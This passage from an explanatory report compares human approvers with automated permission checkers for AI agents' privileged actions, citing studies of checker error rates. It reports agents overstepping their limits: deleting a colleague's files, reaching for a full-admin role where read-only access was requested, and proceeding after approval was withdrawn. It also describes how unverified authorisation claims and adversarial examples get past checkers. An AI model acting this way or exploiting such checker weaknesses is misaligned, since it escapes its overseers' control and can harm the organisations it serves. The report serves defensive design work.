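Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without scrutiny. A similar display for role assignments would list what the account can do before and after the change.

Approvers need this kind of help because an accurate prompt can still give them very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

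An administrator who reviews three role assignments a week is better placed to review requests carefully than a developer who gets 50 prompts in an afternoon, because the administrator has time to recover between requests and isn't waiting to get on with their own task. The testers' 13.6% is therefore probably too low for such an administrator. However, a slightly excessive role is harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command.

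### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, a company's agents make 10,000 requests a year, of which 10 are harmful. One approver reviews them all, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest.

The approver stops nine harmful requests and lets one through. They also refuse 2% of the 9,990 good requests, or about 200, so only 9 of roughly 209 refusals (about 4%) are correct. An approver whose annoyed colleagues keep reporting mistaken refusals will be tempted to refuse less.

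Now suppose only 300 privileged requests reach the approver and software handles the other 9,700. The result depends on how many of the harmful requests are among the 300.

| | All 10,000 reviewed | 300 reviewed, including all 10 harmful | 300 reviewed, including 8 of the 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 9 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Harmful requests let through | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Good requests refused | 200 | 6 | 6 |
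| Share of refusals that are correct | 4% | 61% | 55% |

In the last column, two harmful requests never reach the approver. Reviewing every request would include those two, but at two minutes per request, 10,000 requests would take 333 hours, compared with 10 hours for 300. The approver is unlikely to keep catching 90% of harmful requests under the heavier load. Reviewing everything stops more of them only if the approver still catches over 72%. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the approver would stop one or two.

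### Choosing which actions always ask

The calculation makes the choice of those 300 requests very important. PegasusAI Studio, a system in which AI agents help scientists build and run large computations, is a useful example of how to choose. As Thareja, Rynge and colleagues explain in *Pegasus AI Studio* (2026), its agents follow these rules by default:

- Reading logs and documentation never needs approval.
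- Editing files in the user's own project folders doesn't need approval.
- Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder always does, because the files there include settings that control the agent's permissions.
- Submitting a computation always does, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

A company could apply the same reasoning to its support agent. The agent could look up accounts and draft requests without approval. It would always need approval to assign a role, reset a credential, or change its own permissions or the list of approvers, and no user could turn this requirement off.

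Thareja and colleagues also describe an autopilot level, at which agents act without confirmation, but they have not moved any type of action to it. They first want evidence that agents can carry out an action reliably without human correction. The system records whether a failed computation succeeds on a later attempt and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. When they wrote the paper, they had no answers from users to analyse.

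The approver in PegasusAI Studio is the user the agent is working for, so this design would not stop an impostor. It only illustrates how to decide when to ask for approval.

### Checkers that don't know the rules

An automated checker could handle the other 9,700 requests, or screen the 300 before a person sees them. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers built into Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

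The main set of 128 tasks involved cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and code branches. An answer key for each task listed what the agent was allowed to change. If an action affected anything else, Yang and colleagues labelled it out of scope, whatever the checker had decided. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files and the checker approved, although the answer key listed only the user's own.

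The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of those its own agent proposed, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions, so the results don't show that they could tell out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. Stronger models did not solve the problem. Claude Code's checker appeared to improve with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer many of the questions and the software treats a refusal as a block.

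The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request (for example, that the agent may delete only the user's own files from one project) and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
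|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The paper's abstract gives the fall from 67–92% to 8–26% for the 132 actions, although the detailed results count all 143.

The 132 actions are by definition ones a checker could not have recognised as forbidden from the information it had, so the high rates before the change mostly reflect missing rules rather than poor judgement. The low rates afterwards are close to a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key. A company has to write its own rules without an answer key, and the study did not test incomplete or mistaken rules. It also did not test role assignments or attackers who adapt to the checker.

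In one run, Codex's checker judged that 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions had little authorisation, but it still approved 16 of them, nearly always citing their small scale or the possibility of undoing them. A role assignment can also look small and reversible, so a company should have its checker refuse any role assignment that lacks authorisation, however small the risk seems.

Checkers also need information about what a command refers to. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, which doesn't show who owns the job. Even with the rules stated, a set of models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they were not given the agent's earlier lookups, and 4% when they were. Similarly, a checker that receives only a role's identification code needs to look up what the role allows.

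Stating the rules helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

### Unverified claims of approval

A checker may also receive false or unsupported information. In a system with several agents, it often sees only another agent's summary, which may include a claim that somebody has authorised the change.

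In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested how claims of authorisation affect 11 language models acting as checkers. The test used 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with proper authorisation, such as adding an engineer to an admin role or giving a new employee sudo (the right to run commands as a computer's administrator). Each model judged every action under four conditions: with no claim of authorisation, with a claim labelled unverified, with the same claim but no label, and with a claim labelled verified.

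The table shows how often five of the models approved the risky actions.

| Model | No claim | Labelled unverified | No label | Labelled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |

Most of these models were more cautious when a claim was labeled unverified. Without the label, they treated the claim almost like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly everything whenever any claim was present.

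The label can disappear without an attack. Hu passed labelled claims through one model that summarised them and another that shortened them for storage. Three checkers had approved at most 5% of the risky actions with the label intact, but approved between 57% and 81% after this processing. Telling checkers to reject unverified claims fixed this for two of the Qwen models but made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many more safe requests.

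Most of the models are small, and several are much older than the checkers in current coding agents, so the percentages may not apply to those checkers. A company can avoid the problem with any model. Hu recommends storing the status of an authorisation as structured data attached to the claim. For the contractor's account, the software should look up the director's answer in the approval service's records, as effect binding already requires, and ignore any text about who has approved what.

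*Approve What, Exactly?* found that automated checkers refused far more requests that didn't match the user's task when trusted software, rather than the agent, wrote the description of the request.

### People against automated checkers

The best argument for a human approver is that people know things that nobody has written down. The finance director may know that the department isn't hiring, or that a particular manager never deals with contractors. The study by Yang and colleagues shows how badly automated checkers can do without such knowledge. It also shows how much they improve once someone states the rules, which is a good argument for using them to apply general rules, such as which roles contractors may hold. Stating the rules doesn't help a checker tell whether the manager really asked for this contractor, which the director can settle with a phone call.

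People may also be harder to fool than a checker that reads the same hidden instructions as the agent. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing its checker only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The checker doesn't see the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. But this also hides lookups that a checker may need to identify a job or a role. For role assignments, trusted software can supply the missing information without removing this protection, by fetching the role's name and permissions from the directory and passing them to the checker.

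A third argument for human approval is that a director can be held accountable, unlike a program. But accountability protects the company only if the director reads the requests, and otherwise only gives investigators someone to blame.

The argument for automated checkers is that they are consistent. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode let through. Its performance also stayed the same in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

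But bad role assignments rarely look like the clearly dangerous commands in the test. When Anthropic earlier tested its checker on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A checker could make the same mistake with the contractor's account, because the manager did ask for access, but not for that much.

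Automated checkers can catch an agent trying to use a role with more access than the task needs. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

Attackers can also study a checker. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic's improvements and 7% afterwards. Such improvements reach every customer at once, an advantage over training approvers one by one. But an attack that still works may also succeed against every customer.

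The case for a human approver is stronger for privileged actions. Requests are few enough for someone to read them, and a wrong refusal usually causes only a short delay. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and giving someone an administrator role is such a change.

A checker that can refuse requests but not grant them is still useful. It should be a separate program from the agent, because agents in Santos-Grueiro's tests of five models often went ahead after someone withdrew approval. Requests for roles that are banned outright need neither a checker nor a person.

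How much a person's approval adds to an automated check depends on their attention. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught 90% of what auto mode missed, about 12 commands would have got through instead of 110.

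A company can measure its own approvers in much the same way. Every few weeks, the approval service could send the finance director a fake request for an obviously unsuitable role, and grant nothing if the director approves it. After a year or two, the company would have a rough idea of how often its approvers notice a bad role, instead of having to guess from studies of programmers.
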